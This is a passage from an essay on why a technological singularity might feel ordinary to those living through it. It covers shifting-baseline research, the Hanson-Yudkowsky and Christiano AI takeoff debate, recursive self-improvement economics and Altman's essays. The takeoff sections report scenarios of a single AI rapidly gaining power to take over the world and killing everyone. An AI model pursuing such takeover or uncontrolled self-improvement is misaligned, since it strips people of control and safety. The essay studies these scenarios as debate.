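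Some of these suggestions would help more than others. Suppose a trial has to measure whether patients are alive after five years. A laboratory that runs a thousand such trials at once will still wait five years for the results. If a cure needs ten rounds of trials, each depending on the last, it will take fifty years. Researchers clever enough to need only two rounds would cut that to ten.

Kelly ended by returning to his older theme, calling the singularity an illusion, "always 'near' but never arriving". He predicted that people would build AI and wonder why the singularity had not followed. "Then one day in the future," he wrote, "we'll realize it already happened." Benefits people had expected at once, such as immortality and improved brains, would not have come. Unforeseen benefits would have built up instead, and people would look back and decide that this had been the singularity.

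Kelly must have been using "singularity" in two senses, since something that never arrives cannot have happened already. One is the sudden deliverance that enthusiasts expect, which never comes, and the other is a slow accumulation of unexpected benefits that people name later. He also gave a more believable reason than he had in 2006 for why people would recognize it late. They could see the changes but would be watching for different ones.

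### The 2026 republication

Kelly republished the essay on his blog twenty years after he wrote it; an archived copy dates from 8 February 2026. In a new preface, he wrote that many people still believed they were living through a technological singularity. He called this "an ongoing illusion" and added that a singularity will always appear to be about to happen, even if the shift has already taken place.

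Kelly changed little else. He kept the mistake about logarithmic scales and the extended chart that Kurzweil had rejected. He did add a sentence after the campfire story, saying that the scene could never happen because singularities are visible only in retrospect. This addresses the problem that a caveman in the story notices the singularity, but only by repeating the conclusion the story was supposed to illustrate.

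A reader named Michael raised a better objection in the comments on Kelly's newsletter. He accepted the argument for smooth exponentials but said it did not apply to phase transitions, in which the rules of a system change abruptly even though the quantity behind them changes smoothly. Water in a freezer, for example, loses heat continuously, and a chart of the heat lost would show no special moment, but at a certain temperature the water begins to turn into ice. Michael thought the real question had always been whether new ways of coordinating would emerge and reorganise everything beneath them.

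Kelly, evidently replying to Michael, told him he was right. He wrote that the singularity originally meant a phase transition, and that people later confused this with an intelligence explosion, which was only one way such a transition could happen. "I plead guilty to using that same conflation," he added. He wanted to separate the two, and agreed that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before any singularity brought on by an intelligence explosion.

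This is a large concession. The argument about charts shows at most that the rate of growth does not make any date on an exponential special. If the rules can change abruptly while growth stays smooth, a date may be special for another reason, and a smooth chart gives no warning of it. The argument about perception barely survives. In 2006 Kelly expected a hundred years of life that seemed ordinary, and he can still expect this if the transition comes quickly and people take decades to recognise it.

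Real phase transitions do not support Kelly on this point, because an instrument inside the system can detect them. A thermometer in freezing water falls to 0°C, stays there while the ice forms, and then falls again. A social transition might be detectable in a similar way if someone decided beforehand what to measure, such as the share of business deals made between software programs. Kelly has not proposed such a measurement.

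Some of his readers did not find life ordinary either. One thanked him for the perspective because the pace of change was "feeling out of control these days". Another suggested that the singularity had already arrived and Kelly had not been paying attention, and pasted in a news report about Moltbook as evidence. Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, had opened on 28 January 2026 and attracted roughly 1.5 million of them within days. Kelly could answer that nobody can recognise a singularity so soon, but then he could not tell the reader that it hasn't happened.

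## Why large changes come to seem ordinary: essays and experiments

Kelly thought that people inside a singularity could not perceive it. They might instead notice each change as it arrived and then get used to it. If people's sense of what is normal shifts with recent experience (a moving baseline), they can live through a very large change and find most days ordinary. Several essayists have described something like this, and psychologists can test parts of it.

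### Sterling's banal future

In June 2004 the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a talk about the singularity at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. According to Brand's summary, *Bruce Sterling* (2004), he granted that nobody can properly describe life after a singularity, but guessed that people living then would not feel "post"-anything and would find most things banal. He also guessed that there would be several singularities on different schedules, and that they would keep coming.

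Sterling cited the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as precedents. The bomb is probably the best example. It arrived suddenly and seemed to open a new era, but by 2004 he thought it had blended in with the world's other tools and problems. If he was right, a change can come to seem ordinary even if it was sudden and is still dangerous, as nuclear weapons were in 2004.

Sterling did not think a singularity was close. He could still understand the world of 2004, and although computer networks had sped up wildly, water networks had not. Vinge had written that without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling thought this phrase described the present rather well.

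Sterling returned to the subject in *On Radical Evolution* (Sterling, 2011), a closing address to a conference of ethnographers, who study how people live. He imagines a cheap household robot that an internet company controls. The owner doesn't know why the company charges so little or what it learns about his home, and he doesn't care, because last week the robot caught a rat. He finds the robot unremarkable, though he couldn't explain what is going on.

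Sterling expected drugs and other enhancements to slip into use in the same way, without anyone calling them posthuman. "The sense of wonder has a short shelf life", he said, but he thought the effects of a breakthrough would go on for decades. Altman has since written that wonders become routine. If Sterling is right, people may lose interest in a technology long before it stops changing how they live.

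### A singularity that ended in 1918

Sterling asked his audience to imagine people living after a singularity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks we are those people. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a post on his website Bactra, he wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918.

He argued this by going through a checklist. Technology had grown exponentially, and even geniuses could not predict where it would lead. It had transformed human society, thought and ecology, removed old limits of distance and time, and joined people to machines. He offered markets and bureaucracies as the vast inhuman intelligences of science fiction. They process information on an enormous scale and spread into more and more of life, though he added that they are not intelligent in the way people are.

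Damien Sullivan had said much the same about firms in 1998, but Shalizi's version has an end date, so we can compare the periods before and after the change. People today find factories, clocks and office jobs ordinary. But Shalizi also called the change "profoundly dis-orienting", so he wasn't claiming that it seemed ordinary to the people living through it. A weaver who lost his trade to a power loom had to get used to a new world, while his great-grandchildren grew up in it. So a change can seem normal to later generations, but this is weak evidence that it seemed normal at the time.

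The economist Brad DeLong took up Shalizi's idea and wrote that even in the oldest professions, our ancestors would hardly recognise the rhythm of working life. But he divided the history since 1750 into two stages and ended the second in 2010, whereas Shalizi's singularity was over by 1918.

A reply in The New Atlantis argued that a singularity people could fail to notice, or whose existence they could debate, could not be the one its believers hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all", it concluded, using the theological word for the end of history. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects the singularity to rescue them, but it doesn't refute a definition based on how much the world has changed. Many people also did notice the industrial revolution. A reader added that Vinge considered superhuman minds essential, so whether he could have accepted Shalizi's singularity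 depends on whether a market counts as a superhuman mind.

### How designers make the future familiar

In *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (Ribbonfarm, 2012), the writer Venkatesh Rao proposed that large changes seem ordinary because people live in what he calls a "manufactured normalcy field", a familiar sense of a static, continuous present. He attributes part of it to a natural reluctance to believe that things are changing, and much of the rest to designers.

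His main example is air travel. Airlines keep the rate of climb, the angle of the turns and the acceleration within strict limits, so a passenger travelling at 500 miles an hour feels little beyond what an ancestor could have felt on a boat or a fast chariot. Fighter pilots are trained to experience more of what an aircraft can do, but ordinary passengers experience it only in an emergency, without any training.

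Rao thinks consumer products succeed in the same way, by feeling familiar however strange the technology behind them is. Companies sell a handheld computer as a phone, although they could just as well sell it as a calculator that makes calls. The web reached people as a set of documents. Products that require people to change their habits too much tend to fail, as did Google Wave, which was meant to replace email.

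Rao distinguishes knowing how to use a technology from understanding what it is. Someone can use Facebook perfectly well by thinking of it as a school yearbook that includes everybody, without knowing about the warehouses full of processors that run it. On Rao's account, technology becomes unremarkable partly because people do not understand it.

This is plausible for products, since a company has good reason to make its phone feel familiar, but nobody has a similar reason to make losing a job feel familiar. Rao gives obesity as a case where the field failed. Food became abundant before people knew whether they could cope with it, and they cannot leave eating to specialists. He also thinks that people feel anxious about the pace of change however familiar the products are.

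Rao also did not expect the sense of normality to last. He compared it to a balloon that stretches to take in each new thing and may eventually burst, as he thought it did a couple of times in every human lifetime. His later essay *When Business As Usual Ends* described one such collapse. He dated its start to mid-2016, amid that year's political upheaval, and said that freelancers like himself felt it at once. People inside large institutions carried on as before because their organisations' routines shielded them from the outside world. He thought stock markets took about two years to react and that most businesses had still not done so when he wrote.

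If Rao is right, getting used to change can make the eventual shock worse, because people put off adjustments they will later have to make all at once. But his evidence is mostly his own impressions, and he can explain either calm or panic after the fact by saying that the field is holding or has burst. To test the idea, someone would have to predict which groups would be calm and for how long.

### Nordmann's grandmother

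Rao guaranteed his readers that if they looked back over their lives, they would have no gut feeling of a big change. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had looked back over his own life and felt much the same, but unlike Rao, he argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that there had not been much change to feel.

Nordmann thought that if progress had really been accelerating, his life should have changed more than his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power and the first computers. During those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, credited his own lifetime with the rise of computing and the birth-control pill, and said that biotechnology and nanotechnology had so far not affected his life at all.

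In a comment under the article, a reader called TomC wrote that he had held the same opinion until he tried to list the important changes since about 1957. His list runs to well over a hundred items, including heart pacemakers, cash machines, satellite navigation and container shipping. He wrote that people forget such things until somebody asks, "Well, what about X?"

So the feeling that little has changed could come from a moving baseline or from a real lack of change. Counting inventions doesn't settle the matter either, because a pacemaker and a games console count equally. The figure for child mortality is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But after a fall of 80 per cent, only a fifth of the original deaths are left to prevent, so later medicine could not save as large a share of children however fast it advanced.

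Nordmann also criticized extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the rate had kept rising twentyfold every four years, it would have been far faster than speech by then, at about 1.4 million bits a minute, or nearly 180,000 letters. Nordmann objected that the forecast ignored how hard a person had to concentrate to send each bit, and that nobody knew enough about how thoughts relate to events in the brain.

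He was right that the trend could not simply continue, but researchers have since got round part of that obstacle. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that implants had let a woman with paralysis produce 62 words a minute by decoding the movements she attempted while trying to speak. That is far more than five letters, but still well under half the speed of ordinary conversation.

### What people expect from a growing series

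Kurzweil thought people misjudge exponential growth because they expect a straight line. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the classic experiment on this, published in 1975 as *Misperception of exponential growth*. They gave people an imaginary pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1970 to 1974, and asked for its value in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants estimated less than half of that.

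In a follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers describe the rule that fitted the 1975 results. People multiplied by a constant factor, as they should, rather than extending a straight line, but the factor was much too small. If the true yearly factor is e^b, where e is about 2.718, they behaved as if it were αe^(βb), with α about 1 and β typically below 0.2.

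For the pollution index, b is 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0.2 gives growth of about 22 per cent a year, but the index was growing by 172 per cent. Someone who followed that rule would predict about 400 for 1979, whereas adding last year's increase of 93 five more times would give 613. So Kurzweil was right that people underestimate this kind of growth, but he did not quite identify the mistake.

Wagenaar and Timmers also found that people's forecasts were no better when they saw more points from the same series. If that holds outside the laboratory, checking a trend more often will not by itself improve forecasts of it.

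Presenting the growth differently does reduce the error. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, used a falling series instead of a rising one. When a country's population density doubles, for example, the land available per person halves. People underestimated the change much less with the falling series, and when it was given as numbers, about a quarter of them got it right. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate.

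Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, showed 521 people scatterplots of linear or exponential trends. Participants predicted where each trend would go, either by pointing or by naming a number. They extended the straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. Ciccione and colleagues suggested that people may have sometimes mistaken the exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but less steeply. The bias was smaller when the graph used a logarithmic scale or showed a clean curve instead of scattered points, and among people who knew more mathematics.

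These experiments test whether people can continue a pattern, which is not quite the same as predicting the world. Real growth usually meets a limit, so somebody who refused to believe that pollution could rise 150-fold in five years would have failed the test but might make better forecasts than somebody who passed it.

Underestimating future growth is different from failing to notice past change, because it should make the growth more surprising when it comes. A person who expects the index to reach 400 and then sees it at 22,000 ought to be astonished. In some economists' models of household debt, a borrower who underestimates how fast her debts will grow has to cut her spending plans repeatedly, because every statement is worse than she expected. If people only had this bias, a singularity would feel like one surprise after another. For life to seem ordinary, they must also forget or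 stop caring what they had expected.

### How quickly unusual weather stops being news

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured something closer to that. They collected more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States and counted how many were about the weather in each county each week. They then compared these counts with how unusual the temperature was and how often the county had recently had similar temperatures at that time of year.

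People post less about a warm week where such weeks have become common. For example, suppose two counties had equally cold Januaries in the 1980s and now have an equally warm week in January. People would be expected to post less about it in a county that has had several warm Januaries in a row than in one where this is the first. Moore and colleagues estimated that people's sense of normal weather is based on what happened between two and eight years earlier.

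They also used software to estimate whether the posts expressed positive or negative feelings. After repeated exposure to extreme temperatures, people mentioned the weather less, but their posts were still more negative than usual. Moore said in the UC Davis announcement that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it". So talking about the weather less didn't mean that people had become comfortable with it.

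Moore and colleagues used climate models to look at a longer period, and found that even with large warming, temperatures would stay close to the moving baseline throughout the twenty-first century. For example, if a place warms by 0.03°C a year and people compare each year with the one five years before, the difference is always 0.15°C. After eighty years the place is 2.4°C warmer, but no year has seemed more unusual than any other.

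The same calculation gives a different result for faster growth. If something doubles every year, it is always 32 times as large as it was five years earlier, which is hard to overlook. On the hyperbola y = 1/(T − t), the comparison changes as the special date T approaches:

| Time left until T | Size compared with five years earlier |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5 times |
| 5 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 6 times |
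| 1 month | 61 times |

A person with a five-year memory might find the early part of this curve fairly ordinary, but not the end. For the change to stay unremarkable, her baseline would have to move faster and faster too. Vinge suggested that radical ideas become commonplace more quickly as a singularity approaches, but the weather study does not show whether people's baselines could keep up.

Weather is also an unusually familiar kind of change, because everybody has earlier Januaries to compare a warm one with. When something appears that fits no category people have, they have no recent average to judge it by. They might be more startled by it, or they might do what Rao describes and treat it as a version of something they already know. Posting about the weather is only a rough guide to noticing it, because people have little reason to tell their friends what everyone can feel.

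People can still notice sharp events. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* used 1,605 survey responses to test whether people who had lived through more record-hot days in 2022 rated that year's daytime heat as worse than in previous years. They did, but only slightly, by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for ten extra record days. The records had no clear effect on how people rated hot nights, floods or hurricanes, or on whether they believed in climate change. People apparently noticed the records without drawing a wider conclusion from them.

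### Temperatures and frozen lakes

Whether a change looks gradual also depends on what people measure. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). Some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, which rose slowly and varied a lot. Others saw a chart of whether the town's lake froze each winter. Both charts reflected the same warming, and all participants then judged how much climate change had affected the town.

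In the main experiments, with 799 participants, people who saw the frozen-or-not chart judged the effect to be larger than the other group did. The average difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' answers still overlapped a great deal. Follow-up experiments with another 398 people, together with a computer model of their judgements, suggested that people judged the effect to be larger because the frozen-or-not chart gave the impression of a sudden shift, even though the climate had changed gradually.

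Liu and colleagues call this shift an illusion, and they are right about the temperature. But a small rise past the threshold at which the lake stops freezing determines whether anyone can skate on it. Technology can also be charted in both ways. Chess programs improved over decades, so 1997 is one more point on a slope in a chart of their playing strength, but a chart of whether a computer had beaten the reigning world champion in a match changes from no to yes that year.

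The participants saw decades of winters at once, as a historian would, while a resident of the town sees one winter at a time. Moore's Twitter users judged the temperature by the past two to eight years. If the resident judges the lake the same way, she may find open water in January normal after a decade without ice. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a yes-or-no change stays striking to people who live with it.

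## The takeoff debate: continuous change that nobody could miss

People may get used to a change that is slow enough, so whether a singularity would look smooth from the inside depends a good deal on its speed. AI researchers and economists have argued for years about the speed of the passage to superhuman AI, which they call takeoff. Vinge had measured takeoff in hours or years. Later writers tried to define a gradual takeoff by its effect on the world economy, and the best-known definition describes growth that almost everybody would notice.

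### One project or many

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their old disagreement in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" refers to an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest within weeks or even hours. His argument still relied on the feedback he had described in 1998, in which an AI rewrites its own code, and he thought a small team might find the few insights needed to start it. He considered past economic growth a poor guide because people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

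Hanson expected many projects to advance together. He thought a capable AI would need enormous knowledge and many separate tools, and that its builders would buy, copy and steal improvements from one another, as firms do now. Near the end of the debate, he estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required a single AI to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this meant some sixty doublings of ability, or one every 2.8 hours, and he saw little argument for growth that fast over such a range.

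Even sixty doublings in a week would make a continuous curve, but people outside the project might hear about them only afterward and see a jump. The two men were really arguing about whether improvements would leak out quickly enough for the rest of the world to keep pace with the leader.

Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* have tried to judge who won the debate. One thinks a few questions already have a clear winner but would postpone judgment on most, because the period the debate was about has not yet come. Another says computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky's view suggested it would. If that continues, a small team is less likely to pull ahead unnoticed, though a large company still could.

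### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his expectations on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three exponentials, which he called growth modes, to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 224,000 years | |
| Farming | About 909 years | About 250 times as fast |
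| Industry | About 6.3 years | About 140 times as fast |

In Hanson's model, the world economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, so it has never doubled every 6.3 years, as industry alone would. If a new mode outpaced industry by the same factor that industry outpaced farming, output would double about every sixteen days. Hanson said that the record only "weakly suggests" this, and three modes give only two transitions to extrapolate from. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson had estimated the current doubling time at 15 years and the next at between a month and four years.

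A new mode of growth can take over without any jump in the curve. Suppose the existing economy produces 1,000 units and doubles every 15 years, while a new sector produces 1 unit and doubles every month. Both grow exponentially throughout, but the new sector's share of the total rises from 3 per cent after five months to half after ten and 97 per cent after fifteen.

A new mode of growth takes over more smoothly if it depends on the old one. Hanson's fit suggested that farming replaced hunting but industry worked alongside farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition.

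The same history fits other curves. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* says that the fast growth of the past two centuries could be either a new mode of growth or the latest stretch of one continuous acceleration. Even people who agree on the curve may describe it differently. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a hyperbola fitted to ten thousand years of output is continuous because it follows a single trend, but on the scale of millennia the industrial revolution "exploded out of nowhere". The essay settles on the description "continuous, but fast".

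### Four years before one

Christiano later took up Hanson's gradualist case, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In 2018 he proposed a measurable test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

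The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise any growing economy would pass, because every one-year doubling lies inside a four-year period in which output has at least doubled.

World output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year in recent decades. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. The last column below shows what someone would see if she compared the economy with the one she remembered from five years before.

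| Doubling time | Growth per year | Output compared with five years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 1.2 times |
| 8 years | 9% | 1.5 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 2.4 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 32 times |

People would notice a slow takeoff of this kind even if their sense of normal growth kept adjusting. At 19 per cent growth, the world economy would expand almost as much in one year as it now does in six.

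A takeoff can be continuous without being slow. The economy with the monthly doubling fails Christiano's test although its curve never jumps. It grows by about 5 per cent a year until the new sector becomes noticeable, and then doubles within a year.

The world has never come close to 19 per cent growth, but economists have described a mechanism that could produce it. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that in many standard models, growth accelerates if machines can replace workers very well. Output then pays for more machines, which produce more output, and a shortage of people no longer slows the process. It also acknowledges that growth has been roughly constant since 1900, so nobody has seen this happen in a modern economy.

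### Why the precursors should matter

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI should have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected AI that raised growth to 50 per cent a year before AI that raised it to 100 per cent, probably with years in between.

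He also argues from investors' incentives. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it. The earlier project would have had six months of enormous profits.

He thought the historical record supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts, a research group, has studied that record in more detail. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If a speed record rises by 1 km/h a year and a new machine then adds 50 km/h at once, the discontinuity is about fifty years. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that such large jumps are very rare across technologies. The group found no convincing argument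 for expecting one in AI, though it considers the question open.

AI Impacts has also applied a general form of Christiano's test to the past, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. The only cases it found were thousands of years BC, when estimates of output are little better than guesses. The industrial revolution was not one of them, so by this standard it was a slow takeoff.

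Christiano considered the difference between chimpanzees and people the best argument for a fast takeoff. Their brains are similar, but only people have transformed the planet. If the last AI before a powerful one were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the powerful one would come as a shock. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas engineers work hard to make every AI useful, so useful abilities should appear earlier in AI and improve more steadily.

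In 2021 Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay section by section. On chimpanzees, he argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain opened up a huge range of new abilities, so such changes must exist. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* agrees that they probably do, but thinks the question is whether AI developers would fail to find them. If developers keep finding and using such changes as soon as they can, fewer are left to cause a sudden leap later.

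Yudkowsky also objected that smooth causes often have effects that are not smooth. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, 1,000 neutrons will die out within 10,000 generations, but if the factor is 1.001, they will grow to about 22 million. Engineers can move smoothly from one factor to the other, but the pile will behave very differently. He accepted that some step in any process is continuous at some level, but denied that this made the result look smooth to people.

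He also did not expect the precursors to show up in world output. Regulations and reluctant institutions would keep people from using them widely, so growth might stay near 5 per cent until an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles killed everyone within seconds. Life would therefore seem more ordinary, right up to the end, in the fast takeoff than in Christiano's gradual one, where people would see the world changing around them.

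### More change, sooner

The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion because Christiano's slow takeoff brings large effects earlier. If a slow and a fast takeoff reach superhuman AI in the same year, AI has had more effect at every earlier date in the slow one, because weaker systems have already raised growth for years. Little changes in the fast takeoff until shortly before superhuman AI arrives. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes this point by overlaying the two curves.

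Yudkowsky thought the comparison was unfair because the two sides disagree about when superhuman AI would become possible. In his picture, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, but reaches the top after it. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on assuming the same end date for both curves.

An essay called *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an economic model of takeoff, avoids the problem by asking how long it takes to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs to AI that could do all of them. His measure concerns what AI could do, though, and companies might take much longer to put it to use.

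A continuous takeoff in Christiano's sense would be easy to notice. Four years of growth at 19 per cent would double the economy's output, and somebody would have to build, sell and find a use for everything added. He expected the importance of AI to be obvious to almost everyone by then. Researchers would have time to experiment with safety measures and governments would have time to respond, but they would have only a few years, and the world would be changing very quickly.

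A slow takeoff makes it more plausible that people could follow the change, but it doesn't ensure that anyone could direct it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* suggests that people would have many opportunities to influence events but that there would be "no real locus of control", because governments and companies would all be competing. Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond sensibly just because they had noticed. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, which everybody noticed, and complained that rich countries had stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had their own supplies.

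World output is also an imperfect measure of how much has changed. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods whose prices stay the same. The same basket now costs 55 per cent of what it did, so output rises to about 1.8 times its old level. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper instead, output only doubles. These would be very different worlds, but their output would differ by only about 10 per cent.

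### Whether AI research feeds itself

Christiano responded to the idea of runaway self-improvement by arguing that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the programming in AI laboratories, so researchers could begin to estimate how much AI was contributing to its own improvement.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train a system of a given ability. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further gains in efficiency, though they may already have found the easiest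 ones.

The combined strength of these effects is an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate at which researchers improve efficiency when efficiency itself rises by 1 per cent. This elasticity is the exponent φ in Sandberg's equation. If it is above 1, growth speeds up. In ordinary industries it is well below 1, so firms need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. By their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and research effort has to double for efficiency to double again. The feedback can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

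Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very probably too high, in which case the true gain per point is below 9 per cent.

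At 9 per cent, each gain in efficiency would eventually lead to another gain slightly more than half as large. This would magnify progress from adding researchers and chips, but without those additions the acceleration would fade.

This is a rough average over more than a year, and it could hide a rise in the gain per point, which Cunningham and colleagues expect. If each of the first ten points had added 3 per cent and each of the last six had added 20 per cent, the total would still be fourfold, but the feedback would already have passed the threshold. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to tell a steady gain from a rising one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that measures how much the company uses AI rather than how much it gains from doing so.

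Several things could limit the feedback. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the co-authors, tried to estimate how far extra labour could make up for a shortage of computers, but their results were inconclusive. Other work from 2025 found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only on bigger computers, and progress would stop if the supply of chips did. Chips also need data centres, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

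Acceleration may also come in spurts. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours of computing, split equally between two procedures, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times faster cuts the total to 55 hours. Making it a hundred times faster still leaves 50.5 hours. Researchers would see rapid progress that then almost stopped until AI could improve the other procedure.

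Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while the rest of the economy changed much less. A narrow acceleration is a problem for the idea that nobody could miss a continuous takeoff. People would notice a takeoff in which AI companies had to earn money from their products and spend it on new chips before each advance, but they might not notice a feedback loop that ran mainly through software inside a few laboratories.

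Even the people in those laboratories might not know when they had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, finds that AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. If efficiency starts out tripling every year and the elasticity is 1.01, just above the threshold, efficiency grows a thousandfold in about six years, but its growth rate rises by only 7 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.99, just below it, the growth rate would fall by about 7 per cent over the same thousandfold gain. Efficiency keeps growing in both cases, unlike Yudkowsky's neutrons, which either multiply or die out.

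The paper also complicates Hanson's argument that shared improvements would restrain a takeoff. Sharing can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. Suppose five laboratories each have a feedback strength of 0.5 from their own work and 0.2 from the work of each of the others. Each laboratory's own work falls short of 1, but the work of the other four raises the total to 1.3. Hanson could then be right that no project leaves the rest behind, and all of them could still accelerate.

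## AI executives on living through the singularity, 2017 to 2026

The heads of AI companies can see better than most people whether AI is speeding up AI research, but they also have a large financial stake in what the public believes about it. Among them, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued most fully that a singularity would seem gradual to the people living through it. He made the argument in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", but he had been writing about parts of it since 2017.

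### From the merge to the singularity

In his December 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. People used to call this the singularity, he wrote, but that word "implies a single moment in time", and the merge now looked like a gradual process, which would be harder to notice.

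Altman thought the merge had begun a few years earlier. In his view, phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He believed that no one person understood the algorithms behind them any more. The Nation (2026) traces his claim that the merge had begun to a 2016 interview. So at this stage he saw the change as continuous, and he thought that people could not follow it and that most had not noticed it.

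He did not find it gentle. He wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and could still wistfully remember having an attention span, whereas his friends' young children "don't even know that's something they should miss". This is a rather bleak example of a moving baseline. Adults may never get used to losing something, but the loss becomes normal as children grow up without it.

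Altman also expected the merge to speed up, because hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both improving exponentially, and "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But the product of two exponentials is an ordinary exponential. If hardware and the number of researchers each double every two years, their product keeps doubling every year. He did mention a feedback loop that might produce a double exponential, in which people run AI on their computers and the AI works out how to build better chips.

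Hudson (2017) replied on 7 December that the merge had not started and was not quite the same as the singularity. In the older idea of the singularity, machines would at some point improve too fast for useful forecasts. Altman's version was about people becoming more intelligent, which assumes that the machines "will want to bring us with them".

By February 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman was recommending gradual change as well as predicting it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one. Altman writes in it that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people and governments time to understand what is happening and to adapt. But he also predicts that even if the transition starts slowly, it will happen "pretty quickly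 in the final stages".

Gradual release may not help much in those stages. Suppose a company releases a new system every six months. If its systems double in ability every year, each release is about 1.4 times as capable as the one before. If they double every month, each release is 64 times as capable. To keep the steps small, the company would have to release systems more often, and people would have less time to adapt to each.

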